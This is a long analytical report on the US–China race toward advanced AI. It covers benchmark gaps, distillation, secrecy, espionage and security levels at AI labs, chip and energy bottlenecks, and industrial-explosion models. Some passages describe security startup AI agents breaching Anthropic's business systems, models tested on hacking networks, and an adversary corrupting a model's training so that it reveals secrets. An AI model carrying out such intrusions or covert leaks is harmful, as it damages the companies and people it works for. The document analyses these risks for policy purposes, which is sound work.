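Reliability over long tasks is harder to measure. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, finds Chinese models close to American ones on short tasks and on work in Chinese, but much less dependable on jobs that last for hours, such as changing many files of a program or using several tools in turn. The commentary relies mostly on users' experience and predicts that China will need one to two more years to catch up on complex programming. A small difference in error rates could explain much of this gap, because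 it adds up over a long task, as it does in a long cyberattack.

An average score can hide a large gap in a field that matters in war. Moonshot described Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, but its score in the government hacking tests was less than half of theirs. That gap seems to have narrowed quickly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the new model scored 81 percent on a hacking test, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor, although Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training.

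Followers have an advantage in running costs. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's finding that Chinese models are drastically cheaper to use. A country can run more copies of a cheap model, which helps when many adequate agents can share the work, but helps less when only the best model can solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the Zero Energy network, so more copies would probably not have helped much. Nathan Lambert observes in the newsletter Interconnects that open-weight models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but that by then the best closed models have moved on to more valuable tasks.

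Benchmarks also cannot show who will put a new model to use first. Kyle Dotterrer, an American army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks this will decide who benefits from military AI. In simple terms,

lead in use = lead in models + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

If a country's models are 64 days ahead of a rival's, but its army takes 120 days to adopt each one while the rival's army takes 30, its army would be 26 days behind. The US Department of Defense has ordered its forces to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release, but Dotterrer doubts that they have the computing equipment and specialists to do it.

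### How followers catch up

Dotterrer uses the term "idea fluidity" for how easily AI research spreads. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have built nuclear weapons, because governments can keep enriched uranium and precision equipment from others. AI researchers, by contrast, openly published the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, along with the use of step-by-step reasoning and human feedback. An imitator still needs chips and engineers, but it does not have to rediscover the basic methods.

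DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of rapid imitation. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, it did not publish how it had trained them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 130 days later and matched them on Raschka's index. Dotterrer says DeepSeek recombined techniques from Western research. It used chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. Abiri puts the training cost at $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, but adds that the full development cost was probably much higher. OpenAI's release had also helped DeepSeek by showing that the approach worked. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and within months other Chinese companies were building on its work.

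R1 may also have benefited from distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. DeepSeek openly used R1's own outputs this way to improve a smaller model from Alibaba. Distilling a competitor's model is more controversial, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing so in January 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention such accusations as evidence that a leader could lose much of its lead without losing its model weights, since distillation requires only the access an ordinary customer has.

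Companies can ban suspicious accounts and hide a model's reasoning, but they cannot easily stop distillation while they sell access to millions of people. Distillation is more useful for approaching the leader than for overtaking it, because the follower learns what the released model can do but nothing about models the leader keeps to itself.

Catching up can take much less computing than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10^24 operations. It estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as many for GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier and scored less than 2 points higher. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, newer methods should have reduced the computing needed by a factor of only about 2.3 in that time. Distillation might explain some of the difference. Epoch also labels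 its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

Researchers who change jobs take with them practical knowledge that papers leave out. Abiri cites a count in which 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China, and notes that confidentiality agreements do not stop people from using their general expertise elsewhere. But China seems to need returning researchers less than it did. According to Dotterrer, the share of top researchers working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent between 2019 and 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent and researchers moved between countries less often. Almost half of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied only in China.

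American open-weight models have also become less important to China. Aschenbrenner mentions Yi-34B, a 2023 Chinese model with almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. By December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure, so Moonshot could not have reached its present level just by copying American open weights.

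Even distillation cannot easily explain how Kimi K3.1 Pro came so close to the frontier. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released only 64 days before Moonshot published the Kimi weights. Developing a model of that size usually takes months, so Moonshot had probably done most of the work before Fable 5.1 came out. It may have trained Kimi on the outputs of earlier Claude models, or used Fable 5.1 in the final stages. But it was probably also making many of the same discoveries independently, which a follower can start doing before the leader has finished.

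### If the leaders stopped sharing

Followers have stayed within a year of the leading American companies, even though those companies keep many details of their best models secret. But the followers could learn from each model the leaders released, and they would lose that source of information if a company kept its best model entirely to itself.

Kokotajlo's way of counting ideas gives a rough estimate of how large a lead secrecy could create. Suppose all AI research is public and produces 1,000 ideas a year, of which the leader finds 300. If the leader stops publishing but keeps reading, it still gains 1,000 ideas a year while the follower gains 700. After a year the follower lacks 300 ideas, which would take it about five months to gain. If the leader finds only 30 of the 1,000, a year of secrecy puts it eleven days ahead. Secrecy therefore helps most when a company or country does a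 large share of the world's research. Even after correcting his argument, Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research could probably gain a decisive advantage.

The example assumes that the follower never discovers the leader's secret ideas independently, which is unlikely over a long period. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept this secret, but American academics published the idea in 1976 and a practical system in 1977, about four years after the British had one. Several AI companies now work on similar problems with similar methods, so a secret would probably not last as long. But if AI were doing the research, it could make a great many discoveries in even a few months.

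Secrecy has drawbacks besides lost sales. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A follower cannot get this feedback by distilling the model. But the leader can get it only by letting people use the model, which also lets competitors distil it. Chinese companies might also respond to American secrecy by closing their own models, which would deprive American researchers of a source of ideas.

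A company can avoid some of these costs by using its best model only for its own research and selling a weaker one. It would keep its customers, and unless someone stole the better model, followers could copy only the weaker one. The gap on public benchmarks might stay small while the real gap grew.

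## Espionage: whether secrets can be kept long enough

If a company keeps its best model to itself, rivals have few ways to learn from it except theft. The United States tried to keep the atomic bomb secret by isolating the Manhattan Project's scientists, but Soviet spies still got in. An essay from the Modern War Institute contrasts that isolation with today's AI research, which private companies lead and which owes much to openly shared models.

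### What spies gave the Soviet bomb project

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in 1944. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and information about the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, who also worked at Los Alamos, separately supplied information about the plutonium bomb, so Soviet intelligence could check one account against another. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was nearly a copy of the American one.

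Most estimates of the time this saved are modest. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives six months to two years for Fuchs's information, and the Nuclear Museum gives one to two years. In Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov puts the saving from all the spies at no more than one or two years, because the Soviet Union still had to make its own explosives, reactors and plutonium. The American monopoly lasted just over four years, so on these figures the spies shortened it by a tenth to a third.

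Some witnesses had reasons to favour one answer. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb. This angered the bomb's scientists, who published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. They admitted that the intelligence had spared them false trails, but said it had left many questions unsolved. Frank Close, a physicist who wrote a book about Fuchs, thinks Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*. Close and the scientists may both be right, since even a perfect design saves little time if the plutonium isn't ready.

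Decrypted cables exposed Fuchs's theft only in 1949, and the British arrested him in February 1950, months after the Soviet test. *What's the context?* (2020), an article by the British government's FCO Historians, says the full scale of Soviet espionage took many more years to emerge. The United States did learn that its monopoly was over, because aircraft collected radioactive traces of the test. The Modern War Institute essay predicts no equivalent for superintelligence, so a government might keep relying on a lead that theft had already ended.

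### What a thief could take from an AI company

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND (2026), distinguishes a model's weights from "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. A thief who has the weights can run and adapt the model at once, without doing any research. Stolen insights do nothing by themselves, but they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. One of the paper's examples is training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but could have used it to make all their later models more useful.

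A thief with plenty of chips would benefit from stealing either a model's weights or its training recipe. With the weights, it could run many copies of the model, including copies that do AI research, and learn some of the methods used to build it. A thief with few chips would usually prefer the weights. It could run enough copies for some hacking or intelligence analysis, but it could not carry out a training recipe that needs thousands of chips and skilled engineers. It could still sell the recipe to a richer state.

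Stolen methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a country with a fifth of the leader's chips could train the same model in the same time if it stole about a year and a half's worth of secret methods. At the faster rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, it would need eleven months' worth. But a rival only a few months behind already knows most of the leader's methods, so it has less than eleven months' worth left to steal. It would have more to steal if automated research began producing discoveries that the leader never published.

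Training data is most valuable to a thief that can afford to train large models, and mainly when outsiders could not collect the data themselves, such as experts' corrections or records of how customers use a model. Plans are valuable even to a government with no chips. If it knew when its rival expected to automate AI research, it would know how long it had to secure its networks or prepare sabotage. A well-equipped rival might learn as much from a list of failed experiments as from the details of a successful experiment, because the list would help it avoid approaches that don't work, as Fuchs's information did for the Soviet scientists.

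These secrets take up little space compared with their value. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, so the fifty terabytes that Chinese hackers took from the Pentagon would have held 25 such models. Insights can be much smaller. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

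### How well AI companies guard their secrets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides the usual scale for AI security. It describes five classes of attacker and a security level to match each. A company at a given level can probably stop attackers of that class, though the study calls this only plausible for the top level.

| Level | Attackers | Typical limit of the operation |
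|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders with fewer resources but better access | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

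Companies do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4, but this is one specialist's impression. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the scale to insights in July 2026, think most leading developers may already take the lower levels' basic precautions, but they did not grade any company.

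If Thiergart is right, a leading state could probably steal the weights of most of these companies' models. The most capable states can each carry out more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year. Each operation costs at most a tenth of the roughly $100 million that Abiri gives as the cost of training an American model.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts a first set of requirements for the top level of security, meant to protect against the strongest attackers. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which companies must plan years ahead, and its target date is 2028 or 2029. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass whole teams of the best human researchers in 2027. If both dates are right, the models most worth stealing will exist a year or two before anyone can protect them from a determined great power.

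### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a conference room that its executives used. The authorities arrested one of its engineers on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. His lawyer called the allegations wholly out of character (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

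OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A listening device in a meeting room would be more useful for learning plans and ideas than for stealing weights. OpenAI also said it used its own models to work out where the device had come from (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026), which is a small example of AI helping the defender.

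Later in October, Cathedral, a security startup, revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian news report that draws on The Washington Post. Anthropic said they had seen only limited information from its IT, sales and human resources departments, and no model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the access the same day. Anthropic also said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

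Nobody has found that model weights were stolen in either case. But the Anthropic intrusion shows that AI agents can quickly get into parts of a leading AI company, though the weights are presumably better protected than the sales records. Publicly known incidents are a poor guide to what states can do, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Whether automated research would put an end to spying

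Some people who expect a fast intelligence explosion think espionage would soon stop mattering. Once AI does the research, few people, if any, will understand the leader's methods, so a foreign intelligence service will have hardly anyone to recruit. It cannot place a human agent in a team of AIs, and the leader can watch its AIs far more closely than it could watch employees. The leader's AI should also be better at defending networks than a rival's AI is at attacking them. Finally, recruiting a spy takes months or years, and if research is moving a hundred times faster than before, the secrets may be out of date before the rival receives them.

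Removing human researchers would help to protect methods. The experts in the RAND study rated recruitment, careless talk and other human leaks as the most serious threat to insights, and one knowledgeable employee can be enough to leak them. But other people would still have access to the weights, including those who run the data centres, check security and decide what the AI works on. If they were few and had broad access, each would be more valuable to a spy than an ordinary researcher is now.

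The leader would also need to keep some people involved in research to provide the human oversight that Kaplan considers essential. Overseers who understand the research well enough to notice that something is wrong also know a lot that is worth stealing. Getting rid of them would make a company harder to spy on, but would also make it harder to tell whether its AI was still doing what the company wanted.

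The AIs could leak secrets too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools may show restricted information to employees without clearance, and that an adversary might corrupt a model's training so that it reveals secrets. An automated laboratory might make this worse. If thousands of its researchers are copies of one model, they all share its weaknesses, whereas a spy who recruits one human scientist would still have to recruit the others separately.

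AI also makes break-ins cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on the Zero Energy test network cost $168, so the $10 million budget of an SL4 operation would pay for about 60,000 attempts. But nobody was defending that network. A rival with slightly weaker AI might fail against a network that the leader's AI had secured, as the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy. The leader's advantage in defence would probably be smallest at the beginning, before it had replaced buildings, hardware and software that people had designed. That is also when a theft could most help a rival start automating its own research.

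The time it takes to recruit spies may not slow espionage much. An intelligence service may have recruited its agent years before the intelligence explosion begins, and copying a file takes no longer when research speeds up. The rival could also use its own AI to study what it stole. The rival would be in serious trouble only if its AI were too far behind to understand the leader's methods. Even if espionage ended, a rival could still learn from publications and by distilling released models.

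### What secrecy costs the leader

Protecting insights from the strongest states would greatly change working life at an AI company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on foreign travel. At the highest level of security, staff could not work remotely on the protected methods, and some might live on the site. Nobody could work on more than one of the most sensitive projects, although AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several. The experts in the study mostly agreed that such measures would be costly, but disagreed about when they would be worth it.

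Suppose strict security slows the leader's research by 20 percent but prevents a theft that would have cut its lead from six months to two. After 20 months, the slowdown has set the leader back four months, as much as the theft would have. If the theft had only an even chance of happening, the expected loss from it is two months, and the slowdown matches that after ten months.

These burdens should ease as AI takes over research. An AI can work in a sealed data centre without needing to travel or go home, and the company can give each copy only the information it needs. This seems a better reason to expect secrets to become safer than the idea that spies will have nobody left to recruit. But the leader would need to build the sealed data centre in advance.

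### How much one theft is worth

Let L be the leader's lead in months, and let d be the number of months between the day the leader finishes a model and the day the thief has a stolen copy running. If the thief would otherwise have built an equally good model L months after the leader, the copy is better than the thief's own models for

L − d months

If the lead is six months and the thief is delayed by two, the thief benefits for four months. A six-month delay would make the theft worthless. If research runs at forty times the old pace, a two-month-old copy also lacks progress that would once have taken almost seven years.

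The benefit lasts longer if the stolen model can do AI research by itself. The thief can then start its own self-improvement L − d months earlier than it would have done, and it keeps the progress it makes in that time:

lasting gain = (L − d) × the thief's pace after automating

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it automates research, and its research then moves at 20 times the old pace. Two months later, the thief has a copy of the model that automated the research. As in the earlier example of a company with a fifth of the leader's chips, assume that the pace of automated research is proportional to the number of chips. The table shows the gap between the two six months after the leader automated research.

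| What the thief does | Gap, in years of old-pace progress |
|---|---|
| Steals nothing | 10 |
| Steals the model but does not use it for AI research | 10 |
| Automates research with a fifth of the leader's chips | 8.7 |
| Automates research with as many chips as the leader | 3.3 |

The theft gives the thief a four-month head start in both the last two cases, but a thief with more chips can do more with those months. With too few chips, automating research may not help. If the leader progressed at only four times the old pace, AI researchers running on a fifth of its chips would progress at 0.8 times the old pace. The thief would then do better to leave its human researchers in charge and use the stolen model as an assistant.

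A spy who can deliver every new model is worth much more than a single theft. If the leader finishes a model every three months and the thief has each one running two months later, the thief is always between two and five months behind. The thief can keep this up even with too few chips to do much research of its own, as long as it has enough to run the models. But if progress is 20 times as fast as before, five months would bring more than eight years of progress at the old pace, and the leader might be able to use that advantage before the next delivery.

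## Physical bottlenecks: chips, energy, factories and testing

A model that nobody can steal still gives its owner only ideas until people or machines build something from them. Suppose an AGI thinks of a small underwater drone that could follow enemy missile submarines for months. Seven steps lie between that idea and a working fleet:

1. Design: the AI works out the hull, motors, sensors and software.
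2. Experiment: engineers measure what nobody knows yet, such as how a new battery ages in cold salt water.
3. Prototype: a workshop builds a few drones and finds out which parts don't fit or don't last.
4. Test: the navy sends the drones after its own submarines.
5. Production: factories install tools, find suppliers and start making drones in quantity.
6. Training: crews learn to launch the drones, repair them and interpret their reports.
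7. Organisational change: the navy decides who commands the drones, which older programmes lose money, and how its war plans change.

More intelligence shortens design the most, because design is nearly all thinking. It shortens the next three steps somewhat, since a better design needs fewer corrections, but it does not make the battery age faster.

If design is 20 percent of a ten-year programme, making it instantaneous still leaves eight years. More generally, if design takes a share s of a programme lasting T years, and AI makes design k times faster, the programme takes

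T × (1 − s + s/k)

However large k becomes, the programme cannot take less than T × (1 − s). For the programme to finish in one year instead of ten, AI would have to shorten nearly every step. The table gives invented but plausible times for the drone. In the last column, AI also plans the experiments, replaces some tests with simulation, and runs robots in the factories.

| Step | Years without AI | Instant design only | AI helps with every step |
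|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Experiment | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prototype | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Test | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Production | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Training | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Organisational change | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 4 |

An AGI short of time could also choose a weapon less constrained by these bottlenecks. In the war in Ukraine, makers of small drones that pilots steer through a camera began in artisan workshops, without purpose-built factories. Output passed two million a year, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. But a rival can also easily make weapons that use common parts and simple tools.

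### What simulation can replace

Simulation works well where engineers know the physics and have plenty of measurements to check the results against, as with air flowing over a wing. It works less well for predicting a fight with an enemy who hides important information. A navy can record its own submarines extensively and still know too little about how quiet the enemy's are. Simulations of war also rest on many assumptions, which is one reason Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success.

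Showing that a weapon is reliable also takes a minimum number of tests. To be 95 percent confident that a drone works at least 95 percent of the time, the navy needs 59 successes in a row, since 0.95^59 is just under 5 percent. To show 99 percent reliability with the same confidence, it needs 299. It can run all the trials in the same week if the drones are cheap, but not with large missiles or submarines. Good simulations can replace some trials, but only to the extent that the navy already trusts them. A government at war might accept much weaker evidence, which is reasonable for a new jammer but reckless for a disarming strike on a nuclear power.

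### How long chip plants and data centres take

A large chip plant can hold 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections to supplies such as power and gases. Semiconductor Digest reports an industry estimate that going from permits and design to first production takes 38 months for an American plant and 34 for a European one, while one very large plant in Taiwan took about 20.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 635 chip plants from 1990 to 2020, and TrendForce reports the average construction times. Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* gives averages for the 2010s, when China built 95 plants and the United States built 22. The Taiwanese company TSMC took almost five years to build its first plant in Arizona but now hopes to build others there in about two, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly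 speed up fab building in the US*. Labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers caused much of the delay. An AGI might well help with those, since TSMC's managers apparently learned to deal with them. But even in Taiwan, where it has decades of practice, TSMC needs roughly two years to build a plant.

Data centres are quicker to build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates the typical time from a project's approval to its first running chips in ten countries. *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, 2026) reports Epoch AI's range of times for sites that use around a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that builders in China can finish 100 megawatts of capacity in a year.

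| What | Where | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants, 1990–2020, groundbreaking to production | World average | 682 days | TrendForce |
| The same | United States | 736 days | TrendForce |
| The same | Japan | 584 days | TrendForce |
| Chip plants, 2010s | United States | 918 days | Tom's Hardware |
| The same | China | 675 days | Tom's Hardware |
| Data centres, approval to first running chips | United Arab Emirates | 22 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
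| The same | United States | 24 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| The same | Germany | 42 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| First phase of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene | Texas | 13 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Gigawatt-scale data centres | Sites Epoch AI tracks | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | GlobeSt |
| 100-megawatt data centre | China | 12 months | Everlyn and colleagues |

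Electricity is often the bottleneck for American data centres. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* reports that utilities take four years or more to connect a large one, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive. Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power on site, which is one reason the typical time for an American data centre is still only two years.

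Companies will pay a lot to avoid waiting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, while doubling electricity prices costs $441 million. For AI, then, getting plenty of power soon is worth more than getting it cheaply.

### Chips and electricity in the United States and China

The size of the American advantage in computing depends on what one counts. Avi Parrack of Forethought puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), while Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Somala and Bye (2026) compare the output of the main chip designers on each side in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be about 5 percent of average American power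 generation but 2.5 percent of China's, so China generates about twice as much power.

| Comparison | American side : Chinese side | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips produced, Nvidia and Huawei | 25 : 1 | Somala and Bye |
| National AI computing power, October 2026 | 9 : 1 | Parrack |
| National computing capacity, November 2026 | 7 : 1 | Freedom Frequency |
| National AI computing performance, May 2025 | 5 : 1 | Segal |
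| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | 2.3 : 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Average electricity generation | 1 : 2 | Epoch AI |

China is therefore mainly short of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates this. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated how much power the buildings could use by counting the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which of its chips were inside. Three of the four AI buildings were running, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these do as much computing as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

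That is about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The top of the interval would be only about 12 percent. Horinger is probably among the largest sites in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Comparing single sites overstates the national gap, because China spreads its computing over more than a thousand data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

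More electricity can partly make up for less efficient chips, but not for chips that Huawei can't produce. Huawei's main shortage in 2026 is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory in usable form as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from about three times as much. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, the chips it produced would provide only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

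### Delays for the leader and for its rivals

Construction would slow the leader down, as people who doubt that an AGI lead would last often point out, but it would also slow the follower. If both countries take two years to build a new weapon, a leader three months ahead in AI will still have the weapon three months before the follower.

As with adopting new models, the delay helps whichever country is quicker. A country's lead in weapons equals its lead in AI plus its rival's building time minus its own. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory could take six to nine months to build in China if demand were strong enough, and two years or more in most Western countries. If China needs nine months and the United States 24, a three-month American lead in AI becomes a one-year Chinese lead in equipment. American manufacturers could avoid some of this delay by converting existing car plants,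 which can take six to ten months.

Even an equal delay gives the follower time to look for countermeasures, because a new factory is hard to hide. Cottier and Bye could detect moving fans at Horinger from commercial satellite images. The leader's AI also keeps improving during construction. If new ideas came at four times the old pace, eight years' worth would arrive during two years of building, and the factory's product might be obsolete by the time it opened. The leader can reduce this problem by building flexible factories, but these are slower and more expensive to run than specialised ones.

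But a leader that controls chips can lengthen its rival's delays. In the example, if export controls delayed China's AI by another 18 months, the American lead would be 21 months in AI and six months in weapons. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia, because export controls deny it what it most needs to expand. Anthropic argues that tighter controls could help give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would hurt, but its view on this point agrees with Epoch AI's figures.

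Fewer chips also mean fewer AI workers. Parrack assumes that American and Chinese models are equally good, that China spends half its computing on AI research, and that one American company uses the same amount for its own research. If the United States had nine units of computing to China's one, it would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one. Parrack suggests using this surplus for defence, with several AI defenders for every AI attacker. This assumes the government could use all American chips, but several competing companies own them. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much computing as its Chinese counterpart.

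The controls have gaps. China rents foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents this year, about twelve times what Horinger has, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Renting is the less serious gap for the United States, because in a crisis it could press the owners to cut China off, whereas it could not take back chips already in China.

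### China's industrial strengths

China is adding power on a scale that could offset some of its disadvantages. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a floating platform 70 kilometres off China's southern coast that carries two wind turbines as tall as a 73-storey building. Dan Wang calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society". The contrast is exaggerated, but construction times fit it fairly well.

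Manufacturing speed is a bigger advantage for weapons than for AI. In 2019 Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. The Chinese company Unitree makes about 40 percent of the world's four-legged robots, and Chinese makers have cut prices to more than 90 percent below those of the American company Boston Dynamics. Suppliers, manufacturers and customers work in the same industrial districts, so they can test and correct changes quickly.

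A shortage of AI chips would not necessarily stop China from using its factories. If one H100 could control ten robots, for example, Horinger could control 810,000 robots, about 50 times the number of humanoid robots made worldwide in 2025. So even if the United States had better designs and many more AI workers, China could still build more of whatever both countries knew how to build.

### The industrial explosion

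Robots that can build more robots would weaken the objection that construction is slow. Researchers at Forethought use the term "industrial explosion" for a process in which AI and robots produce factories, power stations and more robots, which then produce still more. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then autonomous factories copy themselves, and eventually machines build things atom by atom. They also discuss a case for output that doubles every week, and ask whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race.

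In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates how fast the second phase could go with existing technology. He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings it owns. If robots do all the work, the economy can make its own workers, and any output that isn't consumed can go into more factories. Using a method by the mathematician John von Neumann, Binder finds the fastest rate at which all these industries could grow together while supplying one another. At that rate, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

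The start would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few machines to make them. Binder expects American electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robots would be a good investment from early on. A $30,000 robot working day and night in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If output doubles every d, a head start of h gives the leader 2^(h/d) times the production of an otherwise equal rival. The present American lead in AI is closer to three months, which would give the United States only about 19 percent more production at yearly doubling. If electricity is a fair measure of industrial size, China starts with twice as much industry, and the United States would need a one-year head start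 at that growth rate to match it. If output doubled every week, a three-month lead would multiply production by about 8,000. An industrial explosion would favour a leader with a short lead only if production grew much faster than Binder's tables imply, or if the leader kept its rival from automating at all.

Binder's estimate could be too low, since he assumes that there is no new technology and that factories are designed around human workers. It could also be too high, because each industry in the tables is an average of many products. The economy can have plenty of electronics overall and still run out of one kind of memory chip. Binder answers a similar objection about labour by arguing that if robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers they freed could do the remaining one, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of people. His argument works if people can retrain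 quickly, which is easier for packing boxes than for installing the machines in a chip plant.

### What robot production shows so far

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, so this growth may not continue. Production of four-legged robots, mostly for inspection and security work, was 81,000 a year and doubling every ten months. Production of industrial robot arms, an older and much larger business, was doubling every eight years.

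They looked at earlier emergencies to see how much a sudden need could speed this up. American production of fighter planes was growing by 25 percent a year before the Second World War and then nearly tripled each year. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing, even with government money. These cases show that output of one product can more than double every year. They are weaker evidence that everything could grow that fast at once, because the factories and workers came from the rest of the economy.

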